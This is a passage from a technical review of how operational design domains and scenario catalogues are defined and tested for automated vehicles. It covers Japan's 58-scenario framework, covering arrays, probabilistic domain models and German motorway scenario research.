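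This check finds errors in the ODD but does not determine whether a scene is inside it. Skoglund and colleagues say their proposal only partly meets their criterion for supporting tests. They give it the same rating for readability and for managing requirements, because the templates do not refer directly to the ISO terms and Pkl has no built-in version history. Default values are another weakness. If an engineer leaves the lane width blank, it is set to 2.7 m, so the finished ODD may contain a limit that nobody chose for this vehicle.

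Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) reviewed standards, industry reports and research in *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, and concluded that the engineering uses of an ODD differ too much for one description to support them all. They also found a lack of methods for managing changes to an ODD. For example, if a developer raises the rain limit from 7.5 to 10 mm per hour, someone has to work out which scenes to add to the catalogue and which old results still apply.

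### The designed domain and the world

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the hierarchy in ISO 34503 does not describe an ODD at all. An ODD belongs to one system and changes with its sensors and design, whereas "rain" and "road type" are attributes of the world in which every vehicle drives. If D₁ to Dₙ are the sets of possible values for n attributes, Shakeri defines the operational domain (OD) as every combination of them:

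OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The ODD is the subset of combinations that satisfy all the developer's statements. For example, three types of road, each with or without a pedestrian, give an operational domain of six combinations. A system designed for motorways without pedestrians has an ODD of just one of these. To monitor its ODD, a vehicle measures the current combination and checks whether it is in the ODD.

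The dispute is partly about names, but it affects the catalogue because engineers who treat the taxonomy as a description of the ODD will use it to generate scenes inside the ODD. In 2024, Shakeri knew of no method for generating scenarios from the attributes of the whole operational domain.

However, the product of all attribute values also differs from the real world, because it includes combinations that never occur and omits everything the taxonomy has no term for, such as the parking chairs on Koopman and Fratrik's list. ASAM, by contrast, uses "operational domain" for the real world. The finished OpenODD standard models the operational domain separately from the ODD, but the terms still cause confusion. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that a Volkswagen engineering manager complained at a 2026 ASAM seminar that the industry does not always distinguish clearly between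 an ODD, a taxonomy, a service area and scenarios.

Translating an ODD into formal rules can also change its meaning. The written ODD for Shakeri's example system allows it to drive on motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", but the corresponding formula requires that no pedestrian is present. If someone gets out of a broken-down car and walks along the motorway, the scene satisfies the wording but not the formula. A tester who used the formula as a filter would discard the scene.

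Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object more fundamentally that the conditions in which a neural network works may not match any human description. People describe a domain in terms of roads, weather and traffic, but the network processes arrays of numbers. In their example, an object-recognition network classifies street art on a building as a bus, which could happen when the road and weather are both well within the ODD. They argue that a more detailed ODD would at best close a few gaps and might give developers false confidence. They want researchers to probe the network to find the conditions it can handle and to design safeguards for the rest.

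This is a proposal without an experiment, and Ryan and McDermid are unsure whether it is feasible. But their objection is sound. Two scenes can have the same value for every attribute in the ODD, and one can still be harder for the network than the other, so one successful test does not prove that the system can handle every scene with those values.

### Scenes just outside the boundary

Suppose the motorway pilot is driving at 100 km/h in light rain and enters a fog bank. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it takes 14 seconds and about 190 m to stop, all outside its ODD. The catalogue should therefore include the fog bank, as it does the cloudburst in the first section.

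ASAM expects engineers to use the ODD to write tests at its edges and to identify how a vehicle might leave it unintentionally. These tests need different pass criteria. If the ODD excludes fog, for example, the car has to recognise fog and then stop or hand over control safely, but it does not have to complete its journey.

A reasonable rule for scenes outside the ODD would be to keep those that the vehicle can get into from a permitted scene before it stops or a driver takes over. For the motorway pilot, these include fog, a cloudburst and a person on the carriageway, but not a mountain track far from any motorway.

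The vehicle also has to measure the conditions that define its ODD. ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring, and Shakeri notes that measurement methods are still largely unstandardised. If a sensor reports 7 mm of rain per hour when 8 mm is falling, the pilot will continue although it has left its ODD. Testers therefore need to vary the sensor's error as well as the rainfall.

### Micro-ODDs: a locomotive in a shunting yard

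Developers can also begin with a tiny part of the domain and extend it step by step. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, defined such a "micro-ODD" for a shunting locomotive in a virtual copy of the Munich North yard. The sky is clear, the time is between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and the locomotive only has to move from track 155 to track 112 and stop there. They divided the route into four sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout became more complex.

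The simulated obstacles were cubes with edges of 0.5 to 3 m, which replaced a list of animals, people and lost cargo. A locomotive has to stop for anything in its path, so its software needs to detect an obstacle but not identify it. Each of eight arrangements was run seven times in simulation with the open-source driving software KaITrain, once with each of six cube sizes and once without a cube, for a total of 56 runs.

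The runs revealed several faults. The software reliably detected cubes of up to 1.5 m on the locomotive's own track. Detection became unstable at 2 m, and the software missed the 2.5 m and 3 m cubes altogether, although the largest was roughly the size of a freight wagon. The cause was an unsuitable setting in the program that groups laser points into objects. The locomotive also stopped for cubes on neighbouring tracks, because its map represented a curving 1.5 km route with only 27 points. When the track was clear, it drove past its destination because the software had no function for stopping there.

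These findings are useful for only 56 runs, but this micro-ODD excludes rain, darkness and coupling to wagons. Repeating the tests in four kinds of weather at three times of day would take 672 runs. Micro-ODDs let developers find basic faults early, but the number of tests still multiplies as the domain grows. Cubes also represent obstacles better on a railway than on a road, where a car must brake for a child but may be safer driving over a plastic bag.

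### How often each condition occurs

An ODD used as a filter gives the same weight to a scene that occurs every day and one that occurs once in ten years. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, adds probabilities to the ODD, because a neural network will always misclassify some inputs and its measured accuracy depends on the mix of tests. In the paper's example, a system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures 94% accuracy, but with the numbers reversed, the result is 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the true figure would be 90.7%.

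Knowing how often each condition in an ODD occurs is not enough to generate tests, because the conditions depend on one another. Suppose a quarter of a railway's operating hours are in summer, and it snows in 5% of all hours but never in summer. A program that drew season and weather independently would generate summer snow in about 125 of 10,000 tests. Deleting those tests would leave too little snow overall, so the program has to generate snow in about 6.7% of the hours outside summer to keep the total at 5%.

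A Bayesian network can represent such dependence. It is a diagram in which each attribute has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the attributes it depends on. These tables soon become unmanageable, because an attribute that depends on five others with four values each needs 1,024 sets of probabilities. Wiesbrock asks modellers only for the overall frequency of each value and a function describing each dependence. Algorithms then calculate a complete network that agrees with both.

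Testers can draw a representative sample of scenes from this network and calculate how many they need to confirm a required accuracy. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, including weather, tracks, level crossings and signals. If the modellers misjudge a frequency, the sample will be wrong too, so they should compare the model with recorded data where they can.

Representative sampling often misses rare dangers. A combination that occurs in one of 100,000 scenes has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 10,000 tests. Developers can instead test rare conditions more often, then weight the results by how often those conditions occur.

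### Operating conditions derived from data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded operation instead of expert rules. Each recorded state is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, such as speed or altitude. A bell-shaped function assigns the value 1 to the point itself and lower values to conditions further away. If αᵢ(x) is the value that recorded point i gives to a condition x, the combined value is

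α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded points each give a condition a value of 0.5, its combined value is 0.75. A condition is inside the domain if its combined value reaches a threshold. The researchers used data they had kept aside to set this threshold so that it would exclude no more than a chosen share of valid conditions similar to the recorded ones.

They tried the method on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose permitted conditions were already known. They used 622,110 recorded states for the system's vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part, and checked a million sample conditions for each. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid conditions, it accepted only 59% of the sampled valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded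 states did not cover large areas of the domain.

The method was much better than the tightest convex envelope around the data, which also encloses any holes. The envelope accepted 54.7% of test points from a region that the researchers had excluded, while their method accepted 4.2%. Supplying examples from the excluded region reduced that rate to 0.55%. The combined value also declines gradually as conditions move away from the recorded ones, so a monitor could warn before the system leaves its domain.

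Christensen and colleagues stress that the derived domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes any dangerous conditions in the recordings and omits valid ones that were not recorded. Missing conditions mainly cause false alarms in a monitor, but they are more serious for a scene catalogue, because testers who filtered scenes by the derived domain would leave out about half of the conditions the system was meant to handle. The researchers intend their method to support expert-written ODDs, not replace them.

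### Covering every pair of values

An ODD specifies where a system may drive but not what it must do there. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, therefore combine the operating conditions with 21 behaviours, such as changing lane or responding to an emergency vehicle. Eight of these behaviours are for motorways, so even the five permitted combinations in the small ODD would produce 40 families of scenarios.

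A more realistic ODD has many more combinations; ten attributes with four values each make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. Pairwise testing has to cover only the pairs of values from two different attributes. There are 45 pairs of attributes with 16 pairs of values each, or 720 value pairs in total. A single test covers 45 of these value pairs, so a tester needs at least 720/45 = 16 tests.

Sixteen tests are not enough to cover all 720 pairs. To do so, they could not repeat any pair, and each value would have to appear in exactly four tests. Any one test would then share a value with three others in each of the ten attributes, which makes 30 shared values. But each of the 15 other tests can share at most one value with it, because sharing two would repeat a pair. Sixteen tests can therefore cover all pairs for at most five attributes.

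A covering array is a list of tests that includes every pair. For ten attributes, 28 tests are enough. A simple way to build the array is to start with the 16-test array for five attributes and copy each column to make ten. This covers every pair except those in which an attribute and its copy have different values. There are 12 such pairs for each of the five attributes, and 12 more tests can cover them for all five at once. A more sophisticated construction might need fewer tests.

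Arrays for real systems are larger because some attributes have many values and every value of one attribute has to occur with every value of another. Wotawa (2022), in *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions*, presents a 39-parameter model for testing emergency brakes. Covering all pairs of values took 993 tests, and covering all combinations of three values took 34,634.

### Crashes found in two emergency-braking systems

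Researchers at Graz University of Technology developed this approach with AVL, an Austrian engineering company. *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions*, by Li, Tao and Wotawa, provided the algorithm that converts an ontology into attributes, values and constraints. The constraints prevent impossible tests, such as those with two vehicles in the same place.

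Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, used it to test two prototypes of an emergency-braking system in simulation. Their ontology was based on the test procedures of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, and included up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. They compared covering arrays with random tests and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the tests that come closest to a crash and recombines them. The figures for the random tests and the genetic algorithm are averages of ten runs:

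| Method | Tests | System 1: all crashes | System 1: into the vehicle ahead | System 2: all crashes | System 2: front of car hits second pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 978 | 36 | 0 | 77 | 1 |
| Every combination of three | 21,418 | 1,851 | 2 | 1,898 | 286 |
| Random | 978 | 39 | 0.1 | 34 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 970 | 198 | 0.5 | 397 | 0 |

System 1 hit the vehicle ahead twice in the three-way tests and never in the pairwise tests. Klück and colleagues regard three-way testing as the most reliable way to find every type of crash, but the larger number of three-way tests could explain this difference. The random tests produced one such crash in 9,780 tests, and at that rate 21,418 random tests would also have produced about two.

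The evidence is stronger for system 2 and the second pedestrian, who crosses from the left. If the random tests had produced these crashes at the same rate as the three-way tests, there would have been about 130 in 9,780 tests, but there were none. The genetic algorithm also found none, while the much smaller pairwise set found one. The algorithm found far more crashes overall because it concentrated on conditions that had already come close to causing a crash, but this focus can lead it away from other types of crash.

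These totals depend on how the tests were generated, so they can't be read as accident rates. With the same software, System 1 crashed in 3.7% of the pairwise tests, 8.6% of the three-way tests and 20% of those from the genetic algorithm. This supports Wiesbrock's objection that combinatorial tests cannot give a valid error rate without information about how often each condition occurs. One defect can cause hundreds of crashes, so the totals also don't show how many separate faults there are. Klück and colleagues count every collision as a failure, including any that no braking system could have prevented.

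### What pairwise coverage misses

The pairwise tests covered all pairs of values but only 42% of combinations of three, 13% of combinations of four and 4% of combinations of five. Random sets of the same size covered 80% of pairs and 34% of combinations of three. Studies of servers and databases suggest that testing combinations of four to six values is enough to reveal all faults. Klück and colleagues consider it an open question how many values must be combined to test automated driving.

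Even complete coverage applies only to the attributes in the model. The 2023 ontology contained moving road users but no roads, signs or other infrastructure, and the researchers warn that their results may change when these are added. Wotawa gives an example from the earlier tests, in which the car did not crash in test 70 on a dry road but crashed when the test was repeated on a wet one. If road surface is not an attribute, tests can cover 100% of pairs without including a wet road.

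Using the ODD as a constraint leaves a similar gap at its boundary. The generator covers every permitted pair, but it cannot produce cases outside the ODD, such as the motorway pilot meeting a fog bank or driving at 100 km/h in moderate rain. Developers need a separate set of tests for these cases, each moving one condition just beyond its limit.

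## Japan's 58 traffic situations: limiting scenes by physical principle

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association derives its list of traffic conditions from physics to avoid gaps, such as a forgotten road surface. Traffic can produce effectively infinite combinations, but light, radio waves, moving bodies and tyres obey a limited number of principles. The association argues that a list based on those principles can be finite and still complete.

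A Toyota-led committee of engineers from eleven vehicle makers is responsible for version 4.0 of the framework, published in March 2026. For cars, lorries and other general vehicles, the framework reduces traffic to 58 functional scenarios. Each combines a road type, a manoeuvre by the automated car and a movement by another vehicle.

### The case against mileage and recordings

The association objects that a long drive may miss conditions that matter, and that companies usually keep the results confidential. Regulators who audit these companies can hardly reanalyse such large datasets. The previous edition, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver 3.0* (2022), also points out that neither law nor public opinion has settled how many kilometres are enough. Completing a set distance therefore does not help to decide who is responsible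 when the vehicle meets a hazard.

The association also criticizes catalogues built from recorded traffic and accidents, citing the German project PEGASUS as an example. It acknowledges that regulators like this approach because public data would free them from relying on each manufacturer's own. But coverage still depends on the amount of data collected. Public recordings also consist mainly of images and vehicle paths, which rarely show why a sensor missed an object or a car lost grip on the road.

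The association uses recordings only after it has drawn up the list, to set the range of values for each scenario and to check whether the list omits anything.

### What can disturb perception, decision and operation

The framework divides driving into three tasks and asks what could disturb each of them:

| Task | Disturbance | Governing physics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Perception disturbance | How light, radio waves and infrared travel | A lorry's radar echo hides a motorcycle |
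| Decision | Traffic disturbance | Geometry and motion of road users | A car cuts in |
| Operation | Vehicle-dynamics disturbance | Forces on the body and tyres | A crosswind on a wet bend |

A condition such as rain can belong in more than one row, because raindrops weaken sensor signals and water on the road reduces grip. The association wants developers to test these physical effects instead of just listing "rain" as a weather condition.

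For perception, it uses a large matrix for each type of sensor, with possible causes of error in the rows and physical mechanisms in the columns. Testers can use one cause in place of others in the same column. For example, an even film of water, ice, snow or mud over a radar weakens the signal in much the same way, so a tester can choose one of them, provided that its range includes conditions at least as severe as any in the ODD. This is sampling by equivalence class, with a physical reason for each class. Testers combine two causes only if their effects could reinforce each other.

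For example, radar can miss a motorcycle beside a large lorry because the motorcycle's weak echo can disappear into the noise. The power of a radar echo is proportional to σ/r⁴, where r is the distance to the object and σ measures how strongly it reflects. A tester can vary the two objects and their positions without listing every model of lorry.

For vehicle dynamics, the association sets a limit on how much of the available grip the car may use. Up to 75%, the car must stay under control, and beyond that it must at least reduce the harm. The sideways grip that a bend requires is

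f = V²/(127R) − i

where V is the speed in km/h, R the radius in metres and i the slope across the road. At 100 km/h on a bend with a radius of 463 m and a 6% slope, f is 0.11. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, such a bend alone uses about half of the grip that the 75% limit allows.

These radii come from Japan's road-building rules, but real roads depart from them, so map data were needed to find which bends exist. For expressways around Tokyo, the data showed many bends with radii under 100 m where the speed limit is 100 km/h, although the rules set a minimum of 380 m even for provisional designs. The formula still applies to such bends. With the same cross slope, a radius of 100 m requires f = 0.73 at 100 km/h, and on the same wet surface a car would have to slow to about 60 km/h to stay within the 75% limit.

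### How the matrix reaches 58

The 58 scenarios all concern traffic disturbances. The association distinguishes four types of road: a stretch without an intersection, a merging section, a branching section and an intersection. The automated car can go straight or change lanes on the first three, and go straight or turn at an intersection. Each combination of road type and manoeuvre is one row, which makes eight rows.

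| Road | The car's manoeuvres | Scenarios for each manoeuvre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intersection | Straight, lane change | 8 | 16 |
| Merging | Straight, lane change | 6 | 12 |
| Branching | Straight, lane change | 6 | 12 |
| Intersection | Straight, turn | 9 | 18 |

At an intersection, another vehicle can go straight, change lane or swerve, or turn. It can come from the same direction, from the side or from ahead, which gives nine scenarios for each of the car's two manoeuvres. Away from intersections, no vehicle comes from the side, but the matrix divides traffic in the same direction more finely. A vehicle travelling in the same direction can accelerate, brake, cut in, cut out or turn, and an oncoming one can drive straight, swerve or turn, which gives eight scenarios.

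For motorways, which have no intersections, the association leaves out turning and oncoming traffic. Three types of road, two manoeuvres by the car and four by the other vehicle (accelerating, braking, cutting in and cutting out) combine to give 24 scenarios.

Within each scenario, the association keeps only the positions and movements that could obstruct the automated car. For example, it excludes a vehicle that turns off behind the car. At this stage, it also treats cut-ins from the left and right as the same scenario.

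This is almost the reverse of the German motorway catalogue by Bagschik and colleagues. Their program removed scenes in which two cars move into the same gap, but the Japanese matrix includes them as cases where the automated car is changing lane while another vehicle cuts in.

Version 4.0 gives the number of positions from which another vehicle can intrude as nine but lists only eight: five next to the car, two at the sides of an intersection and one oncoming. The ninth may be the place ahead of the leading vehicle, which the association adds separately for cut-outs. An annex on motorcycles also mentions eight positions, but these are the eight places immediately around the car.

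The discrepancy does not change the total of 58, because the matrix sorts scenarios by movement and direction. In 2022 the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association counted eleven positions and arrived at the same matrix. But the positions determine how many tests each scenario needs, so a developer who reports covering all 58 should also state which positions they tested.

### One cut-in in words, ranges and exact values

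Scenario 4 is a cut-in on a stretch of road without an intersection. The automated car keeps its lane while a slower vehicle moves in front of it from the next lane.

To turn this into a logical scenario, the association searches recordings from fixed cameras and probe vehicles for matching events. The other vehicle must be slower than the car behind and no more than 100 m ahead, with nothing in between. Its sideways speed must rise from zero and return to zero as it changes lane. From each event, the association takes the two vehicles' speeds, the gap between them and the highest sideways speed.

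These values are not all independent. The maximum speed difference depends on the speed of the car behind and varies with the gap, so the association estimates the frequency of speed difference and gap together. Sideways speed has little connection with either, so the association estimates its frequency separately and multiplies the two frequencies.

For certification under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, the framework gives these ranges:

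| Parameter | Range | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The car's speed | From 20 km/h to its design maximum, here 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Difference in speed | 0–40 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Gap | 0–60 m | 20 m |
| The other vehicle's sideways speed | Up to 3 m/s | 1.8 m/s |

Testers leave out combinations that no vehicle could perform, such as a very low forward speed with a very high sideways one.

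### Reasonably foreseeable and preventable

The ranges still include cut-ins where no driver could avoid a collision, so the association needs a way to decide which collisions count as failures. It starts from a safety principle that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum published in 2019, under which automated vehicles must not cause injury accidents that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

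The evaluation covers only events that are both foreseeable and preventable. If an event is foreseeable but unpreventable, the vehicle should reduce the harm. Events that nobody foresaw but a vehicle could have prevented should inform later designs, and insurance and similar measures have to deal with the rest.

A combination of values counts as reasonably foreseeable if its estimated frequency exceeds a threshold. The association gives no general number for this threshold and says it depends on considerations such as social acceptability. Engineers can use physics to determine whether a cut-in at a given speed is possible, but not to decide how rare it must be before a manufacturer may ignore it.

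The association's own objection to recordings also applies here. The most extreme cut-ins are the rarest, so the outer limits of the range are based on the fewest observations.

The association also excludes what it calls pre-critical conditions, in which danger is developing but not yet present. Its example is a lorry whose load looks likely to fall. It leaves such cases to competition between manufacturers, and the 2022 edition warns that a car braking for every suspicious load could endanger others. A car could therefore pass every test in the framework and still follow a badly loaded lorry too closely. Bagschik and colleagues, by contrast, wanted experts to study how such chains of events begin.

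### The competent and careful driver

"Preventable" means that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided the collision. The framework turns this driver into a model with a few fixed values:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the cut-in | After 0.375 m of sideways movement | How far vehicles normally drift within a lane |
| Judge it dangerous | 0.4 s | Twenty ordinary drivers in a simulator |
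| Begin to brake | 0.75 s | Japanese police and court practice |
| Reach full braking | 0.6 s | Tests with trained drivers |
| Full braking | 0.774 g | Tests with trained drivers |

The drivers in the simulator took about 0.8 s to react to the first cut-in and 0.4 s to the second, which they expected. The association uses the shorter time because it treats noticing the cut-in as a separate step, and its ideal driver is always alert. The association also uses the trained drivers' braking rather than the 0.689 g that ordinary drivers achieved.

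In the example, the other vehicle takes 0.21 s to move 0.375 m sideways. The driver needs another 1.15 s to judge the danger and begin braking. The gap closes at 8.3 m/s, so it shrinks by about 11.3 m before the car slows at all, and by a further 7 m before the two speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 18 m when the cut-in begins. From 20 m a collision is preventable, and from 15 m it is not. (This calculation omits automatic emergency braking, which the association adds to its model.)

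The result is sensitive to the driver's assumed abilities. A road safety manual by the World Health Organization and its partners uses 1 s instead of 0.75 s for the delay before braking. The longer delay would raise the required gap to just over 20 m, so a collision in the concrete scenario would no longer count against the automated car.

The driver in the model only brakes. Steering can avoid some collisions that braking cannot, but the association leaves steering out because a swerve may endanger someone else. "Unpreventable" therefore means unpreventable by braking, and an automated car that detects a free lane beside it might still avoid the collision by steering.

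A different standard applies when the automated car creates the conflict, for example by changing lane in front of someone. It must leave enough room that the other driver does not have to brake or swerve suddenly. If it cannot, it must abandon the manoeuvre.

### From the driver model to a regulation and a standard

Under the association's method for Regulation 157, testers concentrate on the boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions. They simulate cut-ins and cut-outs with gaps at the boundary and 1, 2, 10 and 30 m longer. If the boundary is 18 m, the gaps are 18, 19, 20, 28 and 48 m. The car must avoid a collision in all of these tests. For cut-ins, testers also try a gap 5 m shorter than the boundary, where the car may crash but must keep trying to avoid a collision.

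Before relying on the simulator, testers compare it with the real vehicle in selected scenarios. The real vehicle must end up further from the obstacle than the simulated one, so that errors in the simulator are more likely to understate the car's safety than overstate it.

These tests cover only cut-ins, cut-outs and braking by the vehicle ahead. They also assume that the car perceives everything correctly, on a straight, flat, two-lane road with a friction coefficient of 1.0. The framework also requires the car to cope with traffic disturbances when sensors or tyres are impaired, but passing these simulations provides no evidence that it can.

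The standard ISO 34502 (2022) includes more methods but applies only to limited-access highways. One informative annex describes the approach from physical principles, and another describes criticality analysis, the method that the German VVM project used. Under the standard, developers can use the careful driver to set a test objective, but they can also set a limit on how often dangerous behaviour may occur.

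ISO 34502 states that its scenario-based analysis considers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not the weaknesses of a particular machine-learning algorithm, for which it refers developers to separate analyses of the system. This weakens the claim of completeness, because even if the number of physical principles is finite, that does not limit the ways in which a trained network can misclassify objects.

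### The check against crash records

To find out whether the matrix had missed anything, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association compared it with accident records from Germany, the United States and Japan:

| Records | Covered by the matrix | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| German motorways (GIDAS) | 6,787 of 7,567 accidents (90%) | 780 accidents |
| US motorways (NHTSA) | 6 of 16 pre-crash categories | 10 categories |
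| Japanese roads, vehicles | 99.89% of about 1 million accident scenes | About 1,130 scenes |
| Japanese roads, cyclists | 99.85% of 129,512 accident scenes | 200 scenes |

The German comparison is the most informative because it shows what is missing. Forty-nine accidents involved features of German roads that were absent from a matrix based on Japanese road-building rules. The framework gives their share as 0.006%, but 49 of 7,567 is about 0.65%. The other 731 accidents involved illegal behaviour, such as driving the wrong way or parking on the hard shoulder, or obstacles, animals and other events that are hard to predict. Of the 37 accident codes in this group, the association assigns 28 to illegal behaviour and seven to hard-to-predict events, leaving two unexplained.

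The association considers many of these accidents difficult for an automated car to prevent and suggests stricter enforcement and better traffic rules. This view is reasonable for a wrong-way driver who appears at the last moment, but less convincing for a vehicle parked illegally on the shoulder, which an automated car may be able to see from far away. Elsewhere, the framework requires foreseeable scenarios to account for typical violations by other road users. About one in ten of the German accidents could be classed as foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on which violations are considered typical and which unpredictable.

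In the American comparison, the association likewise attributes the ten missing categories mainly to illegal behaviour and unpreventable events. Covering only six of the sixteen categories does not necessarily mean covering few crashes, because one common category could account for more crashes than several rare ones.

The Japanese result looks much better, partly because of how the association defines coverage. It began with 633,639 accident records from 2018 and 2019 and selected collisions between vehicles. In many of these, an automated car could have been either vehicle, so one accident can produce two scenes. The association then sorted the other vehicle's behaviour into three groups, which are going straight (including stopping and parking), changing lane or swerving, and turning.

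The results table counts as uncovered the 1,136 scenes in which the other vehicle's behaviour falls under "other". (The text gives 1,128, and its number of covered scenes also differs slightly from the table's.) Almost any collision between two moving vehicles would fit one of the three broad categories. The 99.89% figure therefore shows that the categories are broad enough to hold the records, but not that tests within them would include the circumstances that caused each accident.

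The Japanese records also do not distinguish merging and branching sections from other roads, so they cannot be used to check the 24 scenarios for those sections separately. Near misses and ordinary driving must be checked against recorded traffic.

The framework adds eight pedestrian scenarios by combining two locations (at an intersection or elsewhere), two car manoeuvres and two pedestrian behaviours (already in the car's path or moving into it). Only two Japanese accident patterns did not fit, and both involved vehicles reversing. The association excludes them because the accidents happened off public roads, for instance in car parks. This exclusion is valid for a motorway pilot but not for a vehicle that parks itself.

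### More than two vehicles

The matrix covers interactions between two vehicles, except for cut-outs, which also involve an obstacle or slower vehicle further ahead. The framework breaks events in busier traffic into sequences. For example, a leading vehicle brakes suddenly, the automated car looks for a free space, and another vehicle enters that space first.

This gives developers a systematic way to build complex scenarios, but the number of combinations grows again. For a braking lead vehicle, the association divides the area where the car could go into five cells. Each can be empty or occupied, which gives 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, not counting cut-ins by other vehicles. A different trigger or road changes the cells, and the framework gives no total for these scenarios. The diagram of triggers also excludes vehicles approaching from behind, although a car that brakes hard to avoid one danger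 can create another behind it.

Hidden vehicles add more combinations, which the association reduces by keeping only the most dangerous positions. On left and right bends, a lorry ahead can hide vehicles in nine places. The association tests only five, because a vehicle coming from any of the other four would either pass through a nearer place first or leave more time to react. This reasoning works for braking distances but is less certain for perception, since a more distant vehicle may be harder to recognise.

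The framework excludes flooding and disaster-level storms. It assumes that road authorities maintain their roads and will restrict speeds or close roads in extreme weather. But water can cover a road before anyone closes it, and the first vehicle to arrive has to recognise the danger without a barrier or warning sign. Developers who rely on this exclusion therefore need to test separately whether the vehicle detects standing water and stops before entering it.

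### Oncoming vehicles that turn or swerve

The framework provides detailed boundaries for cut-ins, cut-outs and braking, but most of the 58 scenarios exist only as entries in the matrix. Tran, Riviere and colleagues worked out two of the others in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*. In one, an oncoming car makes a U-turn across the automated car's path, and in the other, the oncoming car swerves out of its lane to avoid an obstacle.

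They had to supply the paths, speeds and distances themselves. They report that the association has not disclosed the models or code behind its existing boundaries. This weakens the association's claim to greater transparency, although it publishes the values for its careful driver.

For the U-turn, Tran and colleagues assume that the oncoming driver holds the steering wheel at its limit. The car then turns on a circle of radius

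r = w / sin α

where w is the distance between its axles and α the average angle of its front wheels. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and an angle of 35°, the radius is 4.7 m, and a car moving at 18 km/h is at right angles to the road after about 1.5 s. The careful driver in the cut-in model needs 1.15 s to begin braking after noticing the danger, which leaves very little time.

The researchers calculate what the careful driver would do in each variant and label the variant avoidable if that driver would not collide. They then run the automated driving software on avoidable variants close to the boundary with unavoidable ones. Earlier researchers had called a collision avoidable if different settings of the same path planner would have prevented it. That definition applies only to one planner and cannot reveal a fault in the planner's basic logic.

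Tran and colleagues tested six driving programs trained end to end and Autoware, an open-source driving system that some taxi and bus services use in modified form. All had safety weaknesses in scenarios where the careful driver would have avoided a crash. The systems often failed to predict where the oncoming car was going until the moment of impact. Adding a safety shield, which checks Autoware's control commands as it drives, substantially improved Autoware's results.

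Both scenarios are rare in the Japanese accident records. Away from intersections, with the automated car going straight, oncoming vehicles that changed lane or swerved account for about 2,000 of the million scenes, and oncoming vehicles that turned account for 239, while 481,000 scenes involve a vehicle going straight in the same direction. The matrix includes the U-turn because the movement is possible and can block the car's path. A catalogue built around the most common accidents could easily have omitted it. But someone still had to give the matrix entry exact values and run the tests to learn anything about the software.

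## Checking a motorway catalogue against recorded traffic

The Japanese association checked its matrix mainly against crash records, which leave out journeys without a crash. In a check against ordinary traffic, every moment of every journey has to fit somewhere in the catalogue. *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien für die Fahrdomäne Bundesautobahn* (Weber, Eckstein and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Federal Highway Research Institute, aims to describe driving on German motorways as completely as possible. To check their scenarios against ordinary traffic, Weber and colleagues then wrote a program to find them in drone recordings.

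### Sixty-nine building blocks

Weber and colleagues could not simply merge existing catalogues, because the entries overlap. Overtaking, for instance, contains two lane changes, so a catalogue that lists both counts the same events twice. They looked instead for small parts that do not overlap and that engineers can join into longer scenarios. Their starting point was twelve motorway scenarios from two earlier projects, without slip roads, which they extended and sorted into three groups:

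| Group | What it describes | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving states | How the car's speed depends on what is ahead | 12 | Free driving, following, approaching the tail of a jam |
| Transitions | A change in which vehicle matters for the car's speed | 40 | Another vehicle enters the lane, the car changes lane |
| Superimposed interactions | What other vehicles nearby do at the same time | 17 | A vehicle passes on the left, a vehicle swerves within its lane |

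These numbers count left and right separately. Without that distinction there are 12 states, 20 transitions and 13 interactions.

At any moment a car is in exactly one state or transition, but it can have any number of interactions, including none. To tell the main states apart, the researchers used Wiedemann's 1974 driver model, which compares the gap to the vehicle ahead with the difference in speed. In free driving, the vehicle ahead has no influence. In following, the driver keeps a roughly constant gap without thinking about it. In approaching, the driver deliberately adjusts the gap by braking or easing off the accelerator.

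The transitions include two cars moving into the same lane from opposite sides, a case that Bagschik and colleagues' program deleted. Weber and colleagues ignored intentions and norms as far as possible because recordings rarely show them, so they had no reason to discard a manoeuvre as improper.

The catalogue also has ten complicating factors, such as poor grip, worn lane markings or cargo falling from a lorry. The researchers took these partly from accident databases and the RAA, the German motorway design guideline. A factor can make a scenario harder but cannot form one by itself.

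### A cut-in followed by braking

Suppose a car is driving freely in the middle lane when a van passes on the left, moves in front of it and leaves too small a gap. The driver brakes. In the project's notation, this is

free → enter_lead_l → approach_lead

The van's entry from the left is the transition between two states. The interaction "passed on the left" is superimposed on the first state, which makes this an overtaking cut-in. If the van had been ahead in the next lane all along, the sequence would have the same states but not this interaction, and the researchers would call it a slow cut-in.

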